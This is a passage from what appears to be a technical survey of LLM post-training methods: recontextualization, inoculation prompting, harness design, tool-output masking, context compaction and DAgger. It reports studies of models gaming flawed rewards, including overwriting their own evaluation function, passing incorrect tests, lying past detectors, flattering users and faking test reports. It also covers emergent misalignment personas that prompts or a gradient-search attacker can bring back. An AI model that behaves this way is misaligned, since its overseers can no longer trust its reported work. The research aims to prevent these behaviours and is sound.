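GRPO did better against the attacks on tool use but made the agent less useful. The experiment doesn't show how much of SecOPD's lead comes from the teacher's clean context and how much from having a signal for each token, since GRPO has neither.

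Peng and colleagues examined 46 mathematics problems that the original model solved but the SecOPD model failed. In 20 of them the model switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, in 10 it stopped early, and only four failures came from wrong reasoning. The method assumes that the software marks which parts of the input are untrusted, and it does not protect against a malicious user.

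### Recontextualization

Context distillation removes an instruction between sampling and training, whereas recontextualization replaces it with a more permissive one. Recontextualization addresses rewards that accidentally favour misbehaviour, such as a test suite that accepts code written only to pass its tests. The trainer samples replies under a prompt that discourages the misbehaviour, scores them with the flawed reward, and then updates the weights on those replies under a prompt that permits it. For example, the model might generate a reply under "be honest to the user" and be trained on it under "lie to the user".

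Pairing an honest reply with an instruction to lie is meant to train the model to be honest even when told to lie. If the reply is dishonest, the same instruction makes it an example of following instructions, so rewarding it should not teach the model to lie when told not to. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, by Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), reports that the method kept models from learning to overfit evaluation criteria, write code for incorrect tests, overwrite their own evaluation function or flatter users.

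The effect of changing the prompt between sampling and training depends on which prompt is more permissive. In an early experiment, the method's developers had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 answers to each request, then fine-tuned on the answer that scored best on an easily gamed measure. When both stages used the same prompt, gaming increased, whether that prompt was neutral, encouraging or discouraging. It fell only when the training prompt was more permissive than the sampling prompt. The opposite arrangement, which is context distillation of a bad instruction, encourages misbehaviour during sampling and drops the encouragement in training. It produced a model that gamed its tests even when the labels were perfect.

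A second early experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that favoured lies a detector missed. The importance ratios compared probabilities under the two prompts, and many fell outside GRPO's clipping range, so many replies dropped out of the update. Random training prompts then worked about as well as permissive ones, which suggests that much of the benefit came from weaker training. The developers now recommend calculating both the old and new probabilities under the training prompt. The ratio then starts at 1 and every reply counts, but the ratio no longer corrects for the change of prompt.

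Recontextualization works slightly less well than ordinary training when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training lowered the deception rate from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualized training lowered it to 6.0%. Recontextualization may also weaken instruction-following, because the model repeatedly trains on replies that disobey their prompts. Its developers saw some decline on a standard instruction-following test.

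### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the trainer adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, trains as usual, and removes the request in deployment. The prompt does not need to change between sampling and training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered other questions in English if the prompt was absent, but still often used capitals. In a second test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without the prompt in training, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the prompt was added to only the Spanish examples, the model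 reliably replied in French.

The likely mechanism is the one in the last row of the toy model: a prompt that already produces the trait leaves little for the weights to learn. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures a prompt's contribution as

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, C_s) − log π₀(y | x, C₀),

where π₀ is the model before training, C_s the context with the request and C₀ the neutral context. Suppose a flawed reward calls for a reply to become ten times as probable, and the request alone makes it eight times as probable. Training then has to supply only a factor of 1.25. In line with this, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found in four settings that prompts which elicited the trait more strongly before training gave better protection.

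A more serious use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to behave badly on unrelated questions. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this on three datasets by including one prompt during fine-tuning, "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without the prompt, the models still wrote insecure code but mostly did not behave badly on unrelated questions. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention the flaws in the code gave no protection, so the prompt's meaning mattered.

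Inoculation is also in commercial use. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied it to reinforcement learning at Anthropic, where models had learned to exploit flawed rewards. They used the same prompt for sampling and training, so the data was on-policy for the prompted model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) states that Anthropic has used the technique for Claude Opus 4.6 in high-risk training settings, and for Claude Mythos Preview as a backup measure.

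### When the unwanted behaviour returns

In the toy model, inoculation leaves the trait at 95% whenever the training prompt is present. Dubiński and colleagues found that real models can behave similarly, and that prompts other than the original can also bring the trait back.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset containing 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models trained on this data called themselves Hitler in 31% of replies when asked their name in the format of the training examples. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models when there was no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt as the system prompt, the rate was close to 100%, well above the rate in models trained without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also triggered the persona in some models,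 and so did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A differently worded inoculation prompt contained the persona much better, so the size of the problem depends on the wording.

Other remedies have the same weakness. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions at most 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With a system prompt that asked for answers as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. A developer who tests only with the ordinary prompt would conclude that this model is safe.

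#### On-policy and off-policy data

Because Anthropic's result came from on-policy training, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the source of the data explains the difference. They had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then fine-tuned each model on its own answers and on the other model's, under the same prompt. Training a model on its own unfiltered answers would have produced almost no gradient, as in the example of the coding agent, so they discarded every answer containing a word that begins with "a", along with refusals and correct answers.

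Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers (on-policy) and 21.6% after training on Qwen's (off-policy). Similar and opposite prompts triggered no misalignment in the on-policy version. In a repeat test with a longer prompt, on-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B. The off-policy answers in these tests came from a different model, so the tests do not isolate the effect of changing the prompt.

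According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues also ran a closer test in which they inserted a permissive prompt into finished rollouts and fine-tuned on the result. This did not prevent misalignment, particularly on agentic tasks. The test replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning as well as changing the prompt, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Training on answers that Qwen reasoned about first also seems to reduce misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 18.4% of the time after training on Qwen answers written without reasoning. The rate was 6.3% when Qwen had reasoned first but the trainer removed the reasoning, and 3.1% when the trainer kept it. A reasoning trace that explains why the user wants a wrong answer may work as an additional inoculation prompt.

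#### Behaviour tied to the training prompt

A fixed prompt can limit carry-over even if the prompt is unrelated to the trait, as in the second row of the toy model. According to a replication cited by Africa and Holmes, this explains part of inoculation's measured effect. The replication covered seven set-ups from the two original papers and added irrelevant system prompts, such as a statement about the rotation of Venus. In most of the set-ups with clear results, some irrelevant prompts also suppressed traits when the prompts were absent at test time. Inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. We would expect this if the wanted trait, which the prompt does not request, also becomes tied to the prompt.

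The replication then replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that no fixed wording marked the training data. This restored much of the wanted trait, but in most set-ups it also brought back some of the unwanted one. The experiments used small models with one random seed per result. In the Spanish and capitals test, irrelevant prompts did not suppress the traits. The replication concludes that real inoculation occurs, but its share of the effect varies between set-ups and is hard to measure. A fair test of an inoculation prompt therefore needs a control trained under an irrelevant prompt of similar length.

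### Attempts to contain the trait

Dymkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, add a small set of clean examples to show the model what to do when a prompt does not request the trait. They repeat these examples often and pair them with varied prompts of this kind. This reduces leakage of the trait into responses to ordinary prompts and preserves more of the wanted behaviour, but the trait still appears when a user asks for it.

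Another approach replaces the English request with a new token that has no everyday meaning. The model must first learn what the token stands for, because a token that elicits nothing would not inoculate. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, teach the meaning before the main fine-tuning. They trained a base model with 120 billion weights on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, in which AI systems misbehave inside a "quarantine" context, marked by the token, and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine, and tested it without the token.

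The rate of risky advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Without the documents, the quarantine prompt did not reduce misalignment, so its wording alone did not cause the effect. However, ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more and preserved wanted habits better. The results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion weights, and prompts resembling the training prompt brought misalignment back even without the token.

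Africa and Holmes use less compute to teach the model what the token means. They freeze the network and train only the new token's vectors, on about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. They then fine-tune with the token as the whole system prompt, mix in clean examples, and delete the token's vectors before deployment so that no user can type it.

They compared this new method with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' earlier one on three models of 27 to 32 billion weights. On tasks such as dangerous sports advice, typing the English request made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned after the earlier method and at most 8% after the new one. These figures leave out cases where the comparison was uninformative. The new method also worked against reward hacking but failed against sycophancy and harassment, and one of the models, OLMo, lost part of the wanted behaviour.

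Deleting the token blocks an input but leaves the trait in the weights. Africa and Holmes gave an attacker the weights and used a gradient-based search to write the system prompt. On Gemma, the trait came back almost as strongly as it did after inoculation with an English request. On OLMo it came back about half as strongly, and on Qwen the search failed.

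## Tools and the harness around the model

A system prompt changes only what the model reads, while the rest of the harness also determines which operations the model can request and what happens when it requests one. If a harness offers only a command line, a coding agent that has to change one line of a file must write a shell command with the right quotation marks, and everything the command prints goes into its context. Another harness might add an editing tool and shorten long outputs, so that edits fail less often and more of the context window remains for later steps. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), tools like these raised a 9B model's pass rate on coding tasks by a relative 13.7% without changing its weights.

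### Presentation and available actions

Some harness changes only reorder or relabel the context. They keep the same information, actions, effects and rewards, so the best decision in each state stays the same. Other changes add or remove actions, or alter how the harness executes them, which can change the best decision. For example, once the model has an editing tool, a long shell command may no longer be the best way to change a line.

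Real models often behave differently when the presentation changes, although an agent that always made the best decision would not. Mu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a new interface for computer-using agents raised GPT-4o's accuracy but lowered that of a fine-tuned Qwen model. The interface described the elements on the screen and let the model name an element instead of giving its coordinates.

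### Six harnesses with a known optimum

Separating the two kinds of change requires knowing the best decision in every state. Mu and colleagues therefore used three families of small tasks from MiniWoB++, a benchmark of simulated web pages. In two families, the agent ticks the checkboxes that match a list of words, either exactly or by meaning. In the third, it clicks five numbered tiles in order, but the remaining numbers disappear after the first click. The agent can make at most ten decisions and earns a reward of 1 for completing the task exactly, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per decision. These tasks have so few states that a program can compute the optimal policy.

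Each prompt lists every available action with a one-letter code, so the model's next-token probabilities are its action probabilities. There were six harnesses.

| Harness | What it does |
|---|---|
| H0 | Executes one click or submission per decision |
| H1 | Adds every ordered pair of clicks as a single action |
| H2 | Checks important actions automatically and blocks a wrong one, once |
| H3 | Adds a tool with which the agent can have a program check an action |
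| H4 | Adds the same tool, but another language model does the checking |
| H5 | Has the same actions as H0, with extra instructions |

They trained a copy of Qwen3.5-2B under each harness. The training objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, here the untrained model under the same harness:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − τ log( Π(aₜ | sₜ) / Π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ) ) ], with τ = 0.1

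The policy that maximises J has a simple form:

Π*(a | s) is proportional to Π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q*(s, a)/τ),

where Q* is the return expected after action a if every later decision is optimal. Suppose the reference gives two actions equal probability and the first is worth 0.2 more. The optimal policy then prefers it by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Mu and colleagues combine the value and the reference into a score, F* = Q* + τ log Π_ref, and differences in this score determine the odds between actions. An optimal policy's probabilities therefore reveal how strongly its harness favours one action over another. They don't reveal how much return the harness offers, because adding a constant to every reward changes the return but no decision.

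Training moved the models towards these optima. The mean squared error in their scores fell by 69% to 90% on both training and held-out tasks. When each model was run under all six harnesses, the model trained under each harness had the lowest error under that harness.

### The same best decisions, different behaviour

In the next experiment, Mu and colleagues froze the model trained under H0 and changed only how the harness presented the state. The observation was a JSON object with fields for the instruction, the page's state and the available actions. They reversed the order of the fields, turned the menu of actions into a list, or reassigned the letter codes. They kept the reference policy fixed and confirmed by calculation that the optimal policy was the same each time.

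| Presentation | States where the model's top choice changed | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 85.0% |
| Fields in reverse order | 52.0% | 19.2% |
| Menu as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| Codes shifted by one | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Codes in reverse order | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Codes shuffled | 25.3% | 67.6% |

The result shows how large the effect can be, but it doesn't establish the typical size, because the model was small and had trained with only one field order. Training on several orders might reduce the effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

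When a trained model moves to a new harness, its error in the scores has three parts:

error under the new harness = target shift + training residual + readout drift

The target shift is the optimal score under the old harness minus the optimal score under the new one. The training residual is the error the model already had under the old harness. The readout drift is the change in the scores the same weights produce when they are read through the new interface.

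For example, suppose the optimal score difference between two actions is 0.20 under the old harness and −0.10 under the new one, so the second action is now better. The model's expressed difference is 0.17 under the old harness and 0.05 under the new one. The target shift is 0.20 − (−0.10) = 0.30, the residual is 0.17 − 0.20 = −0.03, and the drift is 0.05 − 0.17 = −0.12. They add up to 0.15, which is the model's error under the new harness, 0.05 − (−0.10). In this example, the drift cancels part of the target shift. In the presentation experiment, the target shift was zero and the residual was small, so readout drift caused the collapse.

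### Ceiling and mismatch

Errors in the scores matter only as far as they reduce the return. Mu and colleagues write the return of weights θ under a harness H as

J(θ, H) = C(H) − M(θ, H)

The ceiling C is the highest value of J that any policy can reach under the harness. The mismatch M is the return that this model loses through its own decisions:

M(θ, H) = τ/(1 − γ) · E[ KL(Π(· | s) ‖ Π*(· | s)) ]

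The average is over the states the model itself reaches, and the discount gives earlier states more weight. An error in a state the model visits often therefore matters more than the same error in a rare one. Training under a fixed harness can change only M. A new presentation with the same reference also does not change C, so reversing the fields left the ceiling at 0.438 but raised the mismatch from 0.015 to 0.484.

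Changing the actions or rewards can change both the highest achievable return (the ceiling) and how far the current policy falls short of it. In one example, an agent chooses once between two actions, with τ = 0.5 and a reference policy that chooses each equally often. Under the old harness, the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, so the optimal policy takes the first with probability 0.88. The new harness lowers the first reward to 0 and raises the second to 2. The ceiling rises from 0.72 to 1.66, but until the policy is retrained it still takes the first action 88% of the time, and its return falls from 0.72 to 0.07. Further training could bring the return to 1.66. For any new second reward between 1 and about 7.4, the return drops at first even though the ceiling is higher.

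### Batched clicks

H1 produced the same reversal in a real model. In the tile task, five clicks take five decisions under H0 but only three under H1, so the discounted reward for success rises from 0.81 to 0.90. The average ceiling over all tasks rose much less, from 0.438 to 0.450. This is probably in part because the reference spreads its probability over a longer menu, which makes it harder to concentrate on the right pair of clicks.

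Mu and colleagues made two copies of the model trained under H0. Each received 1,024 more updates, one under H0 and the other under H1.

| Weights | Harness in the test | Return J | Mismatch M | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained under H0 | H0 | 0.423 | 0.015 | 85.0% |
| Trained under H0 | H1 | 0.313 | 0.137 | 72.9% |
| Further training under H0 | H0 | 0.423 | 0.015 | 83.4% |
| Further training under H1 | H1 | 0.431 | 0.019 | 88.2% |
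| Further training under H1 | H0 | 0.386 | 0.051 | 78.3% |

Switching the frozen model to H1 increased the mismatch about ten times as much as it raised the ceiling. A developer who compared the harnesses using the frozen weights would have rejected H1, but the model trained further under H1 performed best of all. That training also made the model worse under H0, so the improvement depends on using the new weights with H1.

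The identity also implies that the new combination beats the old one exactly when training brings its mismatch below the new ceiling minus the old return, which here is 0.450 − 0.423 = 0.027. The final mismatch was 0.019, so the gain was 0.008, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.014. The gain is small, and the interval accounts for variation between tasks but not between training runs.

### Nine swaps

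There are 30 ways to move a model from one of the six harnesses to another. With the weights frozen, 22 of these moves lowered the return. In 13 of those, the new harness's ceiling was no higher than the old return, so no amount of training could have raised the return above its old level. Mu and colleagues trained the model further in the other nine.

| Swap | Change in ceiling | Return change, frozen weights | Predicted gain | Gain after training | Change in success (points) |
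|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 to H5 | +0.068 | −0.054 | +0.081 | +0.085 | +9.0 |
| H0 to H5 | +0.081 | −0.004 | +0.085 | +0.085 | +8.7 |
| H3 to H1 | +0.078 | −0.040 | +0.075 | +0.083 | +11.7 |
| H4 to H1 | +0.075 | −0.040 | +0.066 | +0.071 | +12.6 |
| H2 to H5 | +0.038 | −0.018 | +0.042 | +0.045 | −0.5 |
| H1 to H2 | +0.030 | −0.055 | +0.039 | +0.042 | +9.8 |
| H0 to H1 | +0.012 | −0.110 | +0.003 | +0.008 | +3.1 |
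| H4 to H3 | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.009 | −0.001 | +0.1 |
| H1 to H0 | −0.012 | −0.060 | −0.003 | −0.002 | −2.5 |

All seven swaps that raised the ceiling ended with a higher return than the original combination, and the two that lowered it gained nothing. The prediction assumes that further training will reduce the mismatch to that of a model trained under the new harness from the start. For the eight swaps that Mu and colleagues predicted in advance, the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.95. The correlation was only 0.17 using the frozen return change and 0.86 using the ceiling change alone, so the ceiling change accounted for most of the predictive power.

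The ceiling can rise without the agent being able to do more. H5 has the same actions as H0, but its extra instructions seem to make the untrained reference model better at the tasks, so the optimal policy incurs a smaller penalty for departing from that model. J includes this penalty, which is how switching from H2 to H5 could raise the return while success fell slightly.

### Five coding harnesses

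Realistic coding tasks have too many states to compute an optimal policy, so Mu and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-luna, in its place. They ran a frozen Qwen3.5-9B under five existing harnesses on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 39 command-line tasks. They estimated the ceiling from the stronger model's success, minus a penalty for departing from the smaller model's usual behaviour, and the mismatch from how differently the two models chose among 13 kinds of action, such as inspecting files or running commands. The accuracies are averages of three runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

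| Harness | Estimated ceiling | Estimated mismatch | Difference | Accuracy | Decisions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 0.431 | 0.134 | 0.297 | 64.1% ± 5.1 | 4.9 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 0.631 | 0.335 | 0.296 | 59.8% ± 7.8 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.590 | 0.382 | 0.208 | 54.7% ± 3.9 | 8.6 |
| Pi coding-agent | 0.383 | 0.206 | 0.177 | 51.3% ± 2.6 | 6.6 |
| DeepAgents | 0.261 | 0.429 | −0.168 | 47.9% ± 3.9 | 14.2 |

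Changing the harness changed accuracy by 16 points with the weights unchanged. Ranking the five harnesses by ceiling minus mismatch gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy, but neither the ceiling nor the mismatch gave that order alone. DeepAgents had the largest mismatch mainly because the model made nearly three times as many decisions under it as under Terminus-2, with a similar loss per decision.

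This is weaker evidence than the web experiments. The estimates come from only three of the 39 tasks. The first two harnesses have nearly equal estimates, and the difference in their accuracy is within the noise. DeepAgents' score of −0.168 can't be a success rate, so only the order of the estimates is meaningful. No one trained the 9B model further under these harnesses, so it's unknown whether the order would change as it did with batched clicks.

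### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Harness effects are also large for frontier models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for the model under one harness and 99.9% under another, on the same games.

The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets the model carry forward only the visible notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations by replacing earlier material with a shorter version. The two headline scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At lower settings, the score fell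 as low as 17.5% with the Standard harness but never below 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

The lower score, 62.7%, allows a fair comparison between Astra and other models because they all face the same minimal interface. The higher score, 99.9%, shows how well Astra plays when it uses the context management that OpenAI designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. With the same harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

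OpenAI had already measured a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. The official harness at the time discarded the private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI says it trains its models, and runs them in its products, with both features on.

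Both harnesses allow the same game moves, but the Standard harness gives the model less information about its own past. This may lower the ceiling on performance, and it probably increases the mismatch with training, because the model trained with its reasoning retained. ARC Prize holds that the Standard harness provides everything needed to solve each game, which would suggest that the mismatch accounts for most of the gap. No published experiment has separated the two effects.

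### Tool outputs in the training loss

When an agent is training, its harness adds text to the rollout that the model didn't write, such as search results and test reports. The learner can compute a probability for these tokens as easily as for the model's own, but they come from the environment, whose probabilities drop out of the policy gradient. Trainers therefore use a mask, mₜ, which is 1 for tokens drawn by the sampler and 0 for prompts and tool outputs:

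gradient = Σₜ mₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | contextₜ) / Σₜ mₜ,

where Aₜ is the advantage. The masked tokens remain in the context, because the model's later actions depend on them.

Suppose a test suite reports "passed" 70% of the time, while the model would predict that word with probability 0.4. Without the mask, a constant advantage of 1 would push up the logit for "passed" by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 on average. In practice the push would be stronger, because rollouts with passing tests tend to get higher rewards. The agent could then learn to write a favourable test report instead of running the tests. Tool outputs can also be much longer than the model's own text. If a rollout has 300 tokens from the model and 2,700 from tools, 90% of the terms in an unmasked update would come from tool text.

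### Shortened and summarised histories

Many harnesses drop or summarise old material during long tasks. If the trainer later joins all the turns into one sequence and scores each token after the full history, it uses a context that the model never had. Call the full history x and the shortened version φ(x). Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, compare the ratio that results with the correct one:

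ρ_flat = π_θ(a | x) / π_old(a | φ(x)), ρ_true = π_θ(a | φ(x)) / π_old(a | φ(x)),

where π_old is the policy that generated the rollout.

For example, an agent finds a file early in a task, and the harness later drops the message containing the file's path. The agent searches for the file again with probability 0.8 given the shortened context, but would do so with probability 0.1 given the full history. Even if the weights haven't changed, ρ_flat is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, while ρ_true is 1.

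Some trainers recompute the old probability with the full history in context too. The ratio is then 0.1/0.1 = 1, so the data looks on-policy, but the gradient still applies to the wrong context. If the rollout succeeds, the update teaches the agent to search for a path that is already in its context. This is an unintended version of the mismatch between sampling under one system prompt and training under another.

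The remedy is to record the exact context of every call, along with the sampled tokens and their probabilities, and to score the tokens in that context. Storing the context as token ids also prevents retokenization. Li and colleagues do this in RTPO (reverse-turn policy optimization), a method for training agents that act over several turns. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, the average ratio between training and rollout probabilities stayed at 1.0 with RTPO. With GRPO on full histories, it rose from 0.89 to 0.97 over 30 steps on mathematics, but reached only 0.83 after 14 steps on questions that required web searches.

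RTPO scored an average of 61.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.7% for GRPO and 57.7% for SeeUPO, an earlier method that also trains turn by turn. RTPO's improvement over GRPO is therefore 8 percentage points. The 21.50% improvement claimed in the abstract is the difference between the two methods' relative gains over the untrained model.

It isn't clear how much of that comes from matching the contexts, because RTPO changes two other things. It compares alternative actions from the same point in a task, and it trains the last turn first, generating fresh continuations as it works backwards. When Li and colleagues removed the context mismatch by giving every method the full history during rollouts, RTPO still beat SeeUPO on four mathematics benchmarks, by 79.1% to 76.3%.

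Matching the contexts also can't restore what the harness removed. SeeUPO solved 23.3% of AIME 2025 problems with shortened histories and 53.3% with full ones.

#### Summaries that the model writes

If the harness prompts the model to summarise the history, the summary's tokens come from the sampler like any others. Mu and colleagues count such a call as one of the model's decisions. Only some training methods include the summary's tokens in the loss.

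*CompactionRL* (2026) splits each rollout into segments for doing the task and segments for writing summaries, and trains on both. *Glasseek* (2026), which trains search agents, masks the summaries and treats them as fixed context for the tokens that follow. Its learner scores each token given the context the model had when it sampled that token. Both methods are consistent with the policy gradient, but masking the summaries omits the summary tokens' contribution to the gradient. The agent therefore learns to act on the summaries it gets but is not directly trained to write better ones.

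An agent may write several summaries in one task, and *RECAP* (2026) notes that the final reward gives only a noisy signal about any one of them. The paper therefore adds a separate training signal that evaluates each summary directly.

### Training the harness and the weights together

The best harness and the best weights depend on each other, so some researchers update both. *Training the Whole Agent* alternates between updating the two, starting from Qwen3.5-9B and a simple coding harness. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the agent's recent rollouts and proposes new tools or hooks (code that gives the agent feedback while it works). The trainer compares the old and new harnesses using the same weights and tasks, then continues training with the one it selects.

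A proposal can raise the success rate and still make training less effective. GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so a task that every attempt solves provides no training signal. The trainer also measures the trainable rate, the share of rollouts that it can use for updates, and accepts a proposal only if one rate improves and the other doesn't fall. It rejected a hook that raised the pass rate by 2.7% but lowered the trainable rate by 7.0%.

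The harness also changed in response to the model's behaviour. Later in training, the agent ran fewer tests before submitting its work, despite reminders. GPT-5.6 Sol then changed the submission tool to run the relevant tests automatically.

On three sets of software-repair tasks, the final agent solved 44.9% on average. The same model solved 35.3% after GRPO with the original harness, even though that run used twice as many training rollouts. Part of the gain came from hints that another model wrote during training and that the developers removed before the final test. Training with these hints and the original harness gave an average of 38.3%.

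In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2026) let the model being trained propose changes to its own harness. After two rounds of alternating weight and harness updates, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's average score on three benchmarks rose from 57.8% to 64.8%. Updating only the weights raised it to 61.9%, and updating only the harness raised it to 60.1%.

Both projects also tested the old and new parts in every combination. The first row of the table averages three benchmarks, and its old weights had already been trained with hints under the original harness. The second row covers only SWE-bench Verified, and its old weights had no such training.

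| Project | Old weights, old harness | Old weights, new harness | New weights, old harness | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training the Whole Agent* | 38.3% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 44.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | 61.0% | 64.5% | 64.4% | 69.5% |

In each case the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains (6.6 points against about 4.1, and 8.5 against 6.9). This fits the finding that training makes a model's preferences specific to its harness. But the difference in the second case is only 1.6 points, which is close to the variation between evaluation runs, and each configuration in *Training the Whole Agent* had a single training run.

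Both projects choose harness changes by how well the current weights perform with them, and a comparison of this kind would have rejected batched clicks. Frequent retraining lets the model adapt to the changes that are accepted, but a change that hurts performance at first may be rejected before the model can train with it. *Training the Whole Agent* reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it, by allowing rejected changes to be proposed again in later rounds.

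Updating the model and harness together may be unnecessary once a good harness has been found. A new copy of the 9B model, trained with the final harness fixed from the start, scored within one point of the jointly trained agent on all three benchmarks. A harness developed against the untrained model gave scores 1.6 to 5.3 points lower.

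## The inputs a deployed model meets

A developer's choice of weights, engine, decoding settings, prompt and harness determines how the agent would respond to every possible input. "Behaviour in deployment" can mean this mapping from inputs to responses, or it can mean what the agent does on average in use, which also depends on the inputs it receives.

### The state distribution

The state distribution is how often a policy reaches each state when it runs in a given setting. For tasks of T steps, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as

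d_Π(s) = (1/T) Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s), with the policy Π choosing every action.

The share of steps at which the agent takes action a is then Σ_s d_Π(s) · Π(a | s).

Suppose a coding agent receives two kinds of request. It runs the tests with probability 0.9 when a user wants a bug fixed and 0.1 when a user wants a throwaway script.

| Where the agent runs | Bug fixes | Scripts | Agent runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
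| Software company | 90% | 10% | 82% |
| Programming class | 10% | 90% | 18% |

The agent usually runs the tests in one place and usually doesn't in the other, though it follows the same rule in both. Someone comparing the logs could easily conclude that they came from two different models.

An evaluation with equal numbers of each request would give 50%, which is wrong for both places. An evaluator who knows the real mix can fix this by reweighting. For the company, each bug fix gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each script 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which corrects the estimate to 82%. This is the importance ratio applied to states instead of actions, and it likewise cannot correct for a kind of request that the evaluation left out.

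### Errors that compound

Users choose the first input, but the agent's actions help create the later ones. An agent that edits the wrong file will next see a confusing error message, and its response to that message leads to another state. Changing the policy therefore also changes the distribution of states the agent meets.

This causes trouble in imitation learning, where a learner trains on recordings of an expert. The recordings contain only states that the expert reached. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in such states.

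1. The probability that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε.
2. In the worst case, the mistake takes it somewhere the expert never went, and it gets every remaining step wrong too. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes in total.
3. Adding up over all steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The total number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per step, the exact worst-case figure is 4.9 mistakes over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

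Ross and Bagnell had earlier proved a general version, in which the learner's extra loss is at most T²ε if the loss at each step is at most 1. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, but in many tasks the loss grows more slowly because the learner can recover from mistakes. For example, an agent that mistypes a command can usually read the error and type it again.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm that collects the expert's advice in the states the learner itself reaches.

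1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each state the learner reached with the action it would have taken there.
4. The trainer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and returns to step 2.

If a policy has error rate ε in the states it visits, its extra penalty is at most uTε, which grows only linearly with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If a mistake is permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

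### On-policy distillation

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) applies this idea to single tokens. As in SecOPD, described earlier, the student writes a reply, and each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. Unlike in SecOPD, both models read the same context, and the teacher is usually a different, stronger model.

| Method | States come from | Training signal |
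|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The expert | The expert's actions |
| DAgger | The learner | The expert's actions |
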